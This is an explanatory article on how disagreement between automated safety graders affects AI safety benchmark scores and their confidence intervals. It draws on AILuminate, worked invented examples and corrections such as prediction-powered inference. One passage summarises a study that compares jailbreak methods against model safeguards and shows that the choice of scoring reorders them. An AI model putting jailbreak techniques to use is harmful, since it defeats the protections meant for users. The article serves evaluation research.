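# Averaging several automated graders to include grader choice in the confidence intervals of AI safety benchmark scores

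## What is a safety benchmark score, and what should its confidence interval contain?

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts, many of them requests for something harmful, with a written standard for which responses are acceptable. The AI model that answers the prompts is the system under test. Its score is usually the percentage of its responses that break the standard, and developers, buyers and policymakers use such scores to compare models. A benchmark can easily produce too many responses to pay people to read, so a grader usually reads them instead. A grader is an automated judge, usually a language model with a prompt, that labels each response safe or unsafe.

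Different graders make different mistakes, so any score depends partly on which grader the evaluator chose. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this choice. To include it, an evaluator can have several graders label the same responses and average their labels, weighting each grader by how well it predicts human judgement. The evaluator can then build the interval from the graders' disagreement and a sample of human labels. Statisticians developed most of these methods for other purposes, and no published safety benchmark seems to report such an interval. Before building one, an evaluator has to decide which quantity it should contain.

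### From a response to a score

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark of the same name from MLCommons, a nonprofit association for AI benchmarking. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and unqualified medical advice. Software sends each prompt to the system under test and passes the prompt and response to the grader, which labels the response "violating" or "nonviolating". The score is the percentage of responses labeled violating, so a system with 240 violating responses out of 12,000 scores 2%. Lower scores are better, and the top grade requires 0.1% or less.

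The label records a breach of the standard, which is not quite the same as harm. Under the AILuminate standard, a response with medical or legal advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, and human annotators do not check whether the advice is true. To train the graders, two contractors collected labels from three human raters for each sampled response and took the majority label. This majority label is one example of a human reference label, the label that people would give a response under a stated procedure. The grader's label is used as a substitute for the human reference label.

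Version 1.0 combined several graders by a rule that MLCommons keeps secret so that nobody can tune a system to it. Messing (2026) reports in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the benchmark has used a deterministic grader trained by MLCommons since version 1.2. Ghosh and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in a version 1.0 score: the sample of prompts, random variation in the system's responses, and the grader's errors, which they judged to be the largest source.

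### Standard error, interval and coverage

The common recipe for an interval deals with the prompts and the random variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of prompts. Another draw would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score over such repeated draws. For n independent responses, of which a share p are unsafe, the estimate is

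SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the 95% interval runs from p − 1.96 SE to p + 1.96 SE. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

The "95%" describes the procedure, not the probability that one particular interval is right. If evaluators repeated the whole study many times, 95% of their intervals should contain the true value. Coverage is the share that actually do. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured coverage in simulations, where the true value was known. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the formula above contained it 92.5% of the time. The formula does worst near 0% and 100%, and good safety scores lie near 0%. If a system gives no unsafe response in 200, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as though the true rate were certainly zero. The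 Wilson interval, one of the replacements the paper recommends, would run from 0 to 1.9%.

The responses also have to be independent. When a benchmark contains many variants of one seed prompt, the variants tend to pass or fail together, so n responses provide less evidence than n independent ones would. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension test. AILuminate's suppliers could write some of their prompts as variants of a seed, so the same problem can arise in safety benchmarks.

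### Three graders, three scores

An invented evaluation will make the difficulty with graders concrete. One system under test has given 2,000 responses to 2,000 independent prompts. Three graders, A, B and C, label all of them. The evaluator also draws 200 responses at random and has people label those, which makes them the labelled subset. The 200 fall into eight patterns, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe:

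| Responses | Human label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 164 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the other 1,800 responses there are only graders' labels. A flags 153 of them as unsafe, B flags 216 and C flags 279. The ordinary formula gives:

| Grader | Flagged, of 1,800 | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
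|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 153 | 8.5% | 0.66 points | 7.2 to 9.8% |
| B | 216 | 12.0% | 0.77 points | 10.5 to 13.5% |
| C | 279 | 15.5% | 0.85 points | 13.8 to 17.2% |

No two of these intervals overlap. For the same system and the same responses, an evaluator who used only grader A would report an unsafe rate of at most 9.8%, and one who used only grader C would report at least 13.8%. Both calculations are correct. A's interval is valid for the rate at which A flags responses of this kind, but it is misleading if read as an interval for the rate at which the system is unsafe.

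### Noise and bias

A grader can make two kinds of error, noise and bias, which affect the interval very differently. Noise is variation between runs, such as when a grader labels the same response differently the second time. Bias is error that does not average out over many responses, so the grader flags too many or too few of them.

To measure noise, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small and now old OpenAI models 50 times which of two fixed answers was better, for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict, and on one task 56% did. Yagubyan distinguishes this instability from systematic bias, sensitivity to the wording of the grading prompt, and disagreement between grader models. The models compared ordinary chatbot answers, so the figures are weak evidence of how noisy safety labels are, but the same distinctions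 apply to those labels.

Noise of this sort causes few problems for the ordinary interval. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from random variation on each question, and the spread of the observed labels already includes both. His derivation concerns randomness in the tested model's answers, but the same algebra works for a grader whose random errors are independent across responses. A noisy grader may require more responses, but the interval accounts for the noise, and the noise's contribution to its width shrinks as n grows.

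Bias does not shrink with more responses or show up in the interval's width. With ten times as many responses and the same share flagged, A's interval would narrow from 7.2–9.8% to 8.1–8.9% around the same centre. More data can therefore worsen coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Messing shows this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. He took the average over three graders and five grading prompts as the true value and built intervals from a single grader and prompt. Coverage was reasonable at 100 comparisons but had dropped to 78% at 2,000.

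A grader can also be consistent and still be biased. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models scored 300 responses three times each on a scale of 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same responses. One of the models, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, but its scores were on average 23 points higher than the human ones. The models are old, and the responses came from GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, but the study is still good evidence that a grader can repeat itself almost perfectly and be far off. It also suggests some caution about deterministic graders, because they remove noise that could warn of an unreliable grader.

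For safe and unsafe labels the bias has a simple form, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive for graders of correct and incorrect answers. Write θ for the true share of unsafe responses, s for the share of those that the grader catches, and f for the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. The grader's expected score is

sθ + f(1 − θ)

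which equals θ only if the misses and the false alarms happen to cancel. In the labelled subset, C catches 18 of the 22 unsafe responses and wrongly flags 14 of the 178 safe ones. Its score there is (18 + 14)/200, or 16%, against a human rate of 11%. A catches only 14 of the 22 and wrongly flags 2, for a score of 8%.

The size of the bias, and even its direction, depends on the system under test. Suppose the two graders keep the same error rates on a much safer system, with a true unsafe rate of 1%. Grader C's score would be about 8.6%. Grader A's would be about 1.7%, which is too high, although A's score is too low when the true rate is 11%. When unsafe responses are rare, false alarms can outnumber misses because nearly every response is safe. Subtracting a fixed five points from grader C's scores would therefore be wrong for most systems.

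AILuminate's designers deliberately accepted a bias of this kind. They tuned the version 1.0 grader to miss few unsafe responses, which led to many false alarms, and Ghosh and colleagues expect it to report more unsafe responses than there are. They reply that the benchmark's grades depend mostly on the ratio of a system's score to that of a reference system, which has the same bias. Using a ratio helps, but it does not cancel a bias that adds the same number of points to both scores. If false alarms add two percentage points to a system at 2% and to a reference at 5%, the ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.57, and the system drops from "Very Good" to "Good" because the boundary between those grades is 0.5.

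### Which quantity should the interval contain?

A confidence interval's coverage is defined only relative to the quantity the interval should contain, and a benchmark score doesn't specify that quantity. For test questions, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two possible quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

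Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can be almost the same, but generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because another draw would have included different questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ordinary formula, standard deviation over √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The evidence comes from 22 language models on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, none of which is a safety benchmark. Generalized accuracy is normally the relevant quantity for safety, because deployed chatbots have to answer prompts outside the benchmark.

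Graders raise the same issue that medical statisticians met long ago with human raters. In *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) advise researchers to decide at the planning stage whether the raters in a study are the only ones who matter, because they do the daily work, or whether they represent a wider population of raters. In a statistical model, the rater is a fixed effect in the first case and a random effect in the second. An interval for a safety score has three possible targets: the score from the particular graders used, the score expected across a wider population of graders, and the score that would come from the people whose judgement the graders imitate.

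One possible definition of the score is the average verdict of a fixed panel, a stated set of graders treated as the only ones of interest. In the example, graders A, B and C, weighted equally, flag an average of 12.0% of the 1,800 responses. A repeat of the study would use the same three graders, so the interval only needs to allow for a new sample of responses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) takes this approach to a panel statistic on a language-inference dataset. It computes the interval by resampling the 1,000 items and restricts it to the nine graders in the study. A fixed panel makes sense when a benchmark's rules name the graders and everyone is graded the same way.

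Another is the average over a population of possible graders, of which A, B and C are a sample. This would interest someone who plans to repeat the evaluation with a different grader and wants to know how much the result might change. The interval must then include the between-grader variance, which measures how much scores differ when different graders score the same responses. Using more prompts does not reduce this variance. Messing builds intervals that allow for new graders and finds that they are too wide if the target is the fixed panel, with coverage of 99 to 100% instead of 95%. The weak point of this target is the population, because no list of possible graders exists and evaluators choose theirs for price, reputation or convenience rather than at random.

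The remaining target is the rate of human reference labels, which is the share of responses that people would call unsafe under the stated procedure. Lee and colleagues define the true value this way, and it is usually what readers of a safety score want. The standard is written for people, the graders learn from people's labels, and a statement such as "this system gives an unsafe response one time in nine" is about the responses, not the grading software. Averaging over more graders does not by itself recover this rate. If graders in general flag responses too readily, the average over all possible graders is also too high, and an interval with perfect coverage of that average can still miss the human rate. Agreement among graders does not show that they are correct either. Messing notes that judging a grader's correctness requires outside evidence, such as human labels or items with known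 answers.

Human reference labels also have a weakness, because they depend on the labeling procedure. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a protocol fixed in advance resolves their disagreements. AILuminate uses such a protocol, a majority vote of three raters, but MLCommons also commissioned psychiatric experts to label responses about suicide and self-harm, because the average annotator may miss some of the unacceptable ones. Expert labels would give a different rate, which would change the true value that the interval should contain. A report of the score should therefore describe the labeling procedure.

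With a procedure in place, the labelled subset alone gives a valid interval for the human-label rate. People called 22 of the 200 responses unsafe, or 11.0%, with a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval of 6.7 to 15.3%. (The Wilson interval is 7.4 to 16.1%. If the target were only these 2,000 responses, and not others like them, the ordinary interval would narrow slightly to 6.9 to 15.1%.) The main advantage of this result is that no grader influences it. But the interval is 8.7 points wide, compared with 2.6 for A's, which is too wide to distinguish a system that is unsafe one time in fourteen from one that is unsafe one time in seven. To match the width of B's interval with human labels alone, people would have to read about 1,670 responses.

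## How far do safety scores move when the grader changes?

The three graders in the invented evaluation scored the same responses at 8.5, 12.0 and 15.5%. Real graders can differ by more. Messing measured grader disagreement on AILuminate using 141 usable responses from four chatbots (Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) to 36 of the benchmark's demonstration prompts. Three graders labeled every response under five wordings of the grading prompt, with eight repeats, so he could split the variance of the average score by source.

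The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance, because some graders flag more responses than others. Another 16.7% came from graders disagreeing about particular responses, beyond their general tendency to flag more or fewer. Differences between responses within a hazard category contributed 20.8%. Prompt wording contributed under 0.5% on its own, but the interaction between wording and grader contributed 12.4%. A new wording apparently raises one grader's score and lowers another's, so the effect mostly cancels in an average over graders but remains in full when an evaluator uses only one.

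The three terms that involve graders account for 73% of the variance. Messing repeated the calculation with each grader left out in turn, and the share stayed between 68 and 83%, so no single grader explains the result. Across this test and a second one, in which language models labeled political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than standard errors that included these sources of variance. An interval of plus or minus 1 point should therefore have been plus or minus 2.1 to 3.3 points.

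The percentages are rough because three graders are too few to estimate a variance precisely, and only about 6% of the cases, the equivalent of eight or nine responses, were not plainly safe. Most of the disagreement was over whether a borderline refusal was good enough. The shares also depend on the size of the test. With the official 12,000 prompts, differences between responses would contribute far less variance, while the choice of grader would contribute as much as before, so the grader's share would be larger than 43.8%.

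In Messing's projections, adding graders reduced the standard error most for the money. Going from one grader and one wording to three of each would cut it by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Splitting the variance shows how much graders disagree but not why. Some of the disagreement is noise between runs, some arises because one grader has a stricter threshold than another, and some because graders interpret what the policy forbids differently. Averaging affects these three causes very differently.

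### Noise, thresholds and wording

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested the causes separately. Their graders decided whether an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, had broken a written safety policy. One grader labeled all 500 records of agents' actions, drawn from two public benchmarks, and the others labeled 200 to 245.

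Weng and colleagues first ran each grader three times on identical input. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, keeping only versions that three annotators agreed were equivalent in six respects, such as scope and exceptions. Finally, on 200 records, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations".

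| Grader | Labels that differ between identical runs | Labels changed by equivalent rewording, beyond noise | Labels changed by strict-to-lenient switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Random variation between a grader's runs barely moves a score, because labels change in both directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found the same with older graders that pick the safer of two responses. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between runs, even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. But each system's win rate moved by only half a percentage point.

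Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changes the score much more. Across the five graders, the switch changed 516 labels, all but one from unsafe to safe. Almost none of these changes offset each other, so the unsafe rate on these records falls by 32 to 71 percentage points, depending on the grader. The drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because Weng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases for half of their sample from this benchmark, and such cases make up only about a tenth of the full benchmark. In these cases, the human label itself depends on how strict the standard is.

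A grader's labels should change when the policy changes. But most policies only partly define the threshold, which is a problem for benchmarks because graders then apply different thresholds under the same policy. Pairs of graders given the same records and policy agreed on 63% to 88% of labels.

Rewording the policy without changing its meaning clearly changed the labels from three of the four small graders. The largest effect came from rearranging the policy's sentences, for example by switching between active and passive voice, which changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's labels beyond noise. Moving an exception from the middle of the policy to a section at the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Gemini 3 Flash also returned many answers in a broken format, and the 7.6% in the table would be 26.6% if all of these counted as changes. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale grader in the study,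 showed no effect beyond noise. This suggests stronger graders are less sensitive to wording, although one model is weak evidence.

Different graders' labels mostly changed on different records. For every pair of graders, both labels changed on less than 20% of the records where at least one did. This fits Messing's result that wording affects each grader but has almost no effect on their average.

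### One set of responses, scores from 7% to 64%

The widest spread in safety scores comes from a Chinese-language benchmark. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran seven off-the-shelf graders on 35,508 responses from four chatbots to adversarially worded questions. The reference labels are weaker than human ones. Three strong language models labeled each response, and a fourth settled their disagreements. Experts then checked 20 to 80% of the cases, more often where the models had disagreed, and replaced the labels they thought wrong. Excluding the disputed cases, 20.1% of the responses were unsafe by these labels.

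Yang and colleagues report how many of the unsafe responses each grader caught and how many of the safe ones it flagged. Putting those rates into the formula from the previous section, sθ + f(1 − θ), gives the score that an evaluator would have reported with each grader:

| Grader | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 7.1% |
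| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 15.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 24.0% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 63.8% |

Qwen3Guard appears twice because it has a third label, "disputed", for doubtful cases. An evaluator who needs a yes or no has to count those cases as one or the other, and that choice moves the score from 14.6% to 24.0%. The grader and its output are the same in both rows, so only the threshold differs.

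Much of the variation among the other graders also looks like a difference in threshold. When a grader's threshold is stricter, it flags more unsafe responses but also more safe ones, and the table roughly follows that pattern except for PolyGuard. PolyGuard flags about as many unsafe responses as Llama Guard 4 but eight times as many safe ones, so no change of threshold could turn one grader into the other. PolyGuard even flags safe responses more often than unsafe ones, as it might if it were classifying the question instead of the answer.

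A grader can score close to the reference rate and still misclassify many responses. YuFeng-XGuard's score of 22.7% is the closest to the reference rate of 20.1%, but the grader misses more than a third of the unsafe responses, and 44% of the responses it flags are safe. The missed unsafe responses and the wrongly flagged safe ones happen to roughly offset each other at this unsafe rate.

### Different readings of the policy

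Yang and colleagues ran each grader with its own recommended template, so the graders were not all applying the benchmark's policy. In one of their examples, a chatbot is asked to translate a French sentence into Chinese. The sentence says that smoking is one of life's pleasures and that talk of its dangers only creates panic. The chatbot translated it faithfully, which is unsafe under the benchmark's policy because the response passes on a harmful message without correcting it. MD-Judge flagged the response, but YuFeng-XGuard did not. The disagreement is about whether a translator is responsible for the content, so neither more runs nor a stricter threshold would settle it. Reasonable people could take either side, so the policy has to state the answer.

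Such differences can completely reorder a set of results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods of getting round a model's safeguards, using the same 50 requests on each of three models. They scored the outcomes in three ways. The simplest was a keyword search, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The others were a trained classifier and a language model given a written rubric about whether the response is specific and convincing.

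One method succeeded in 96.0% of cases by keyword search, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the rubric. It ranked first of the eight methods by keyword search and last by the rubric. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed contained neither a refusal nor an answer to the request. The procedures differed partly in which of several responses they scored, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that their comparisons are statistically significant, but neither point is likely to explain a gap of 93 points.

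Averaging the three figures gives 54%, which measures neither how often the model failed to refuse nor how often it gave harmful help. Adding graders would make the average more precise, but it would still combine different quantities.

### Which differences averaging removes

Averaging works when graders' errors are largely independent and fall on both sides of the correct label. Random noise meets both conditions fairly well, but systematic errors offset each other only if the graders are biased in different directions.

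Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had 11 graders, all from 2024 or earlier, compare a response with a copy of itself, so the correct verdict was always a tie. In one version, the copies were identical and only their order could affect the verdict. In another, one copy began with an apology but was otherwise unchanged and no safer. They measured each grader's preference on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is unbiased.

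The preference for whichever copy came first ranged from −36 to 64 across the 11 graders but averaged only 3, because graders leaned both ways and their biases mostly canceled. The preference for the apology ranged from −49 to 97 and averaged 46. Nine of the 11 graders clearly favored the apology, so averaging left nearly half of the largest possible bias in place. The apology mattered less when the graders compared responses from two different systems, shifting the share of wins by at most 15 points. These graders are old and newer ones may be less easily swayed, but averaging any set of graders cancels bias only to the extent that they lean in opposite directions.

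Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined graders by majority vote. Their best panel had three members, chosen partly because their biases opposed one another, and it was much more robust than the typical single grader. The panels agreed with human annotators about as well as the best single graders. Single graders agreed with people on 62 to 71% of pairs. Apologies and order still had some effect. Choosing members with opposite biases is sensible, but it requires knowing the biases beforehand.

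If graders differ in threshold, their average corresponds to a threshold somewhere in the middle, which need not be the one in the policy. The seven Chinese-benchmark graders have an average score of 21.2% when "disputed" is counted as safe. This is very close to the reference rate of 20.1%, but only because PolyGuard's false alarms happened to offset the unsafe responses that the other six missed. Without PolyGuard, by far the least accurate of the seven, the average drops to 14.1%. Averaging also cannot recover an unsafe response that every grader passes, and on two kinds of question no grader caught much more than a quarter of the unsafe responses.

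*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) used the majority vote of three graders, Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, to test whether a modification made small open models safer. On 275,966 responses from 15 benchmarks, all three graders agreed 22.4% of the time, and pairs of them agreed 36 to 54% of the time. Nearly all of the tasks had two possible labels, so three coin tosses would have agreed 25% of the time. Agreement this low means that some graders lean in opposite directions, or perhaps that the software misread some of their answers. The benchmarks also include tests of general knowledge and excessive refusal, and the study has no human labels to show which grader was right, so the figures are a poor guide to safety graders in general.

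These results show how weak graders can change a conclusion. For one family of models, the majority vote gave a safety gain of 8.5 points, while Qwen alone gave a gain of 12.1 and each of the other two graders gave a loss of 0.1. For a second family, the majority vote gave a gain of 3.5 points, while the individual graders gave a loss of 3.0, a gain of 2.0 and a loss of 22.0, which average to a loss of 7.7. The single-grader figures omit one or two models from each family, which may explain part of the gap, but a majority vote and an average of scores are different calculations, and one can show a gain where the other shows a loss.

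### How AILuminate combined its graders

AILuminate is the best-known safety benchmark to have used a panel of graders for its official scores. Ghosh and colleagues describe the version 1.0 panel as a mixture of fine-tuned models, models with specially written grading prompts, and standard safety classifiers. Each grader had an adjustable threshold based on the entropy of its output,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

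where p(c) is the probability that the grader gives to the label c, safe or unsafe. Entropy measures the grader's uncertainty. With natural logarithms, a grader that gives one label a probability of 99% has an entropy of 0.06, and one that gives it 55% has an entropy of 0.69. By adjusting the treatment of uncertain cases, the designers could trade missed unsafe responses against false alarms.

Another program, the combiner, merged the graders' labels into one. MLCommons considered several rules for doing this and chose the one that passed the fewest unsafe responses and gave the most repeatable results. The rule is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was an average, a vote or something else. The choice of rule can change the score a great deal. In the invented evaluation's labelled subset, the score is 16% if one flag is enough to call a response unsafe, 13% by majority vote, and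 7% if all three graders must agree. The human rate is 11%. A designer who mainly wants to avoid missing unsafe responses would lean towards the one-flag rule.

Since version 1.2, MLCommons has used a deterministic grader that gives each response a single label, so there is no longer a panel of graders whose disagreement could be included in a confidence interval. The published uncertainty in version 1.0 did not include this disagreement either. Ghosh and colleagues give an error band whose upper limit is based on how often the combined grader passes unsafe responses and whose lower limit is based on how often it flags safe ones. The band can span several of the benchmark's grades, and it is wider for less safe systems.

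The AILuminate band includes the grader's error rates, which the ordinary interval omits. An evaluator can estimate those rates only by comparing the grader's labels with human ones. The band has no stated coverage, so it is not a confidence interval, and it leaves out the sampling of prompts and the random variation in the system's responses. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separates the variance due to prompt wording, temperature or their interactions with the grader.

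## What do human labels repair when there is one grader?

In the invented evaluation, the human labels alone give a valid but wide interval, and the graders' labels give narrow intervals for the wrong quantity. Combining the two kinds of label gives an estimate that is right on average whichever grader is used, and more precise than the human labels alone if the grader is good.

### Adding back the grader's average error

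Write Y for the human reference label of a response and g for the grader's label, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The human rate equals the grader's rate plus the average difference between the two labels:

mean(Y) = mean(g) + mean(Y − g)

This is true of any grader, however bad. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the two terms on the right from different responses. The grader's rate comes from the N responses that only the grader has labeled, and the average difference comes from the n responses that humans also labeled. The evaluator adds this average difference, called the rectifier, to the grader's rate to correct it.

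Grader A flagged 8.5% of the 1,800 responses without human labels. In the labelled subset it flagged 8.0%, while people called 11.0% unsafe. The rectifier is therefore +3.0 points and the corrected score is 11.5%.

Because the two estimates use separate responses, their sampling errors are independent and their variances add:

Var = Var(g)/N + Var(Y − g)/n

The term with N is small when the grader has labeled many responses. The other term depends on how often the grader is wrong, because Y − g is 0 when the labels agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. The variance of Y − g is therefore the share of mislabeled responses minus the square of the rectifier. Grader A mislabels 10 of the 200, which gives 0.050 − 0.030² = 0.0491. The standard error is √(0.0778/1,800 + 0.0491/200), or 1.70 points.

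| Grader | Raw score | Rectifier | Corrected score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5% | +3.0 | 11.5% | 1.70 points | 8.2 to 14.8% |
| B | 12.0% | −1.0 | 11.0% | 2.02 points | 7.0 to 15.0% |
| C | 15.5% | −5.0 | 10.5% | 2.26 points | 6.1 to 14.9% |
| Human labels alone | | | 11.0% | 2.21 points | 6.7 to 15.3% |

The raw intervals did not overlap, but the corrected ones nearly coincide. The remaining differences come from chance in which responses were selected for human labelling. The corrected score equals the human rate in the labelled subset, 11.0%, plus the grader's score on the 1,800 responses minus its score on the 200. Grader A's rate was half a percentage point higher on the 1,800, which suggests that the 200 were slightly safer than the rest, so its estimate rises by that amount. Grader C's rate was lower on the 1,800 than on the 200, so its estimate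 falls.

With human labels, the choice of grader mostly affects how wide the interval is, not whether it is valid. Even replacing the grader with a coin toss would give a valid interval, but the standard error would be 4.3 points.

### Correcting by the grader's error rates

An older correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. It starts from the expected score given earlier, sθ + f(1 − θ), where s and f are the shares of unsafe and safe responses that the grader flags. Solving for the true unsafe rate θ gives

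θ = (score − f) / (s − f)

In the labelled subset, grader B catches 16 of the 22 unsafe responses (72.7%) and flags 8 of the 178 safe ones (4.5%). Its score of 12.0% becomes (12.0 − 4.5)/(72.7 − 4.5), or 11.0%. The same calculation gives 11.8% for A and 10.3% for C, close to the PPI results. The variance is

Var = [ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/n₁ ] / (s − f)²

where p is the raw score and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the labelled subset. The standard errors come to 2.47 points for A, 2.78 for B and 2.94 for C. All three are worse than the 2.21 points from simply ignoring the grader. Dividing by s − f magnifies every error in the numerator, and the estimate of s rests on only 22 responses.

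In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples the error-rate correction has a larger variance than PPI unless the grader is perfect, in which case the variances are equal. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the grader. For each of three pairs of chatbots, they treated a random 10% of the 414 to 494 votes as the labelled subset and repeated the split 1,000 times. Coverage of the nominal 90% intervals from the raw grader scores ranged from zero to almost 100%. The error-rate correction reached 100% coverage, but only because its intervals were 76 to 96 points wide on a 100-point scale. PPI's intervals were 35 to 44 points wide.

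Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend the error-rate correction, along with a small adjustment to the interval for small samples and a plan for how many responses of each type people should label. They prefer this correction mainly because s and f are properties of the grader, whereas the rectifier also depends on how many responses are unsafe. In the earlier example, grader C's error rates are unchanged, and it gives a system with a true unsafe rate of 1% a score of 8.6%. Reusing the rectifier of −5.0 points would give 3.6%, while the error-rate formula would give the correct 1.0%.

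This advantage matters only when the human labels come from a different set of responses than the score does. If the evaluator draws the labelled subset at random from the responses being scored, the unsafe rate is the same in both by design, so the extra variance brings no benefit.

Lee and colleagues also derive when their correction beats human labels alone. If a grader is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses and has labeled an unlimited number of them, it must be right at least 85% of the time when half the responses are unsafe, 92% when 11% are, and 99% when 1% are. The 99% threshold is discouraging for safety benchmarks, where good systems have very low unsafe rates. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, a different test of chatbot answers.

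### When a grader makes the interval wider

PPI can also do worse than human labels alone, as it does with grader C. If a grader called everything safe, its score would always be zero, its rectifier would be the human rate, and PPI would return the human-only estimate. That grader would make 22 mistakes in the labelled subset, while C makes 18. This small improvement doesn't make up for the sampling error in C's own score.

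The problem is much worse on safer systems. If the true unsafe rate were 1%, grader C would be wrong about 8% of the time, mostly through false alarms, while calling everything safe would be wrong 1% of the time. With the same 200 human labels, PPI with grader C would have a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 0.7 for the human labels alone.

PPI++, a later version by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, fixes this with a tuning factor λ that sets how much the grader counts:

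estimate = human rate in the labelled subset + λ × (grader's score on the other responses − grader's score on the labelled subset)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. The variance is smallest at

λ = N/(N + n) × Cov(Y, g)/Var(g)

where it equals

Var(Y)/n × [ 1 − ρ² N/(N + n) ]

and ρ is the correlation between human and grader labels. Var(Y)/n is the variance of the human-only estimate and the bracket is never above 1, so a correctly tuned grader cannot widen the interval. For safe and unsafe labels, Chen and colleagues show that no other standard estimator built from the same labels has a smaller variance in large samples.

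| Grader | ρ² | λ | Tuned score | Standard error, untuned | Standard error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.75 | 11.4% | 1.70 points | 1.62 points |
| B | 0.43 | 0.57 | 11.0% | 2.02 points | 1.73 points |
| C | 0.40 | 0.48 | 10.8% | 2.26 points | 1.77 points |

Tuning most helps the worst grader, C, which goes from slightly harmful to almost as useful as B. All three graders now beat the 2.21 points from human labels alone. The derivation doesn't require g to be 0 or 1, so g could be an average of several graders' labels.

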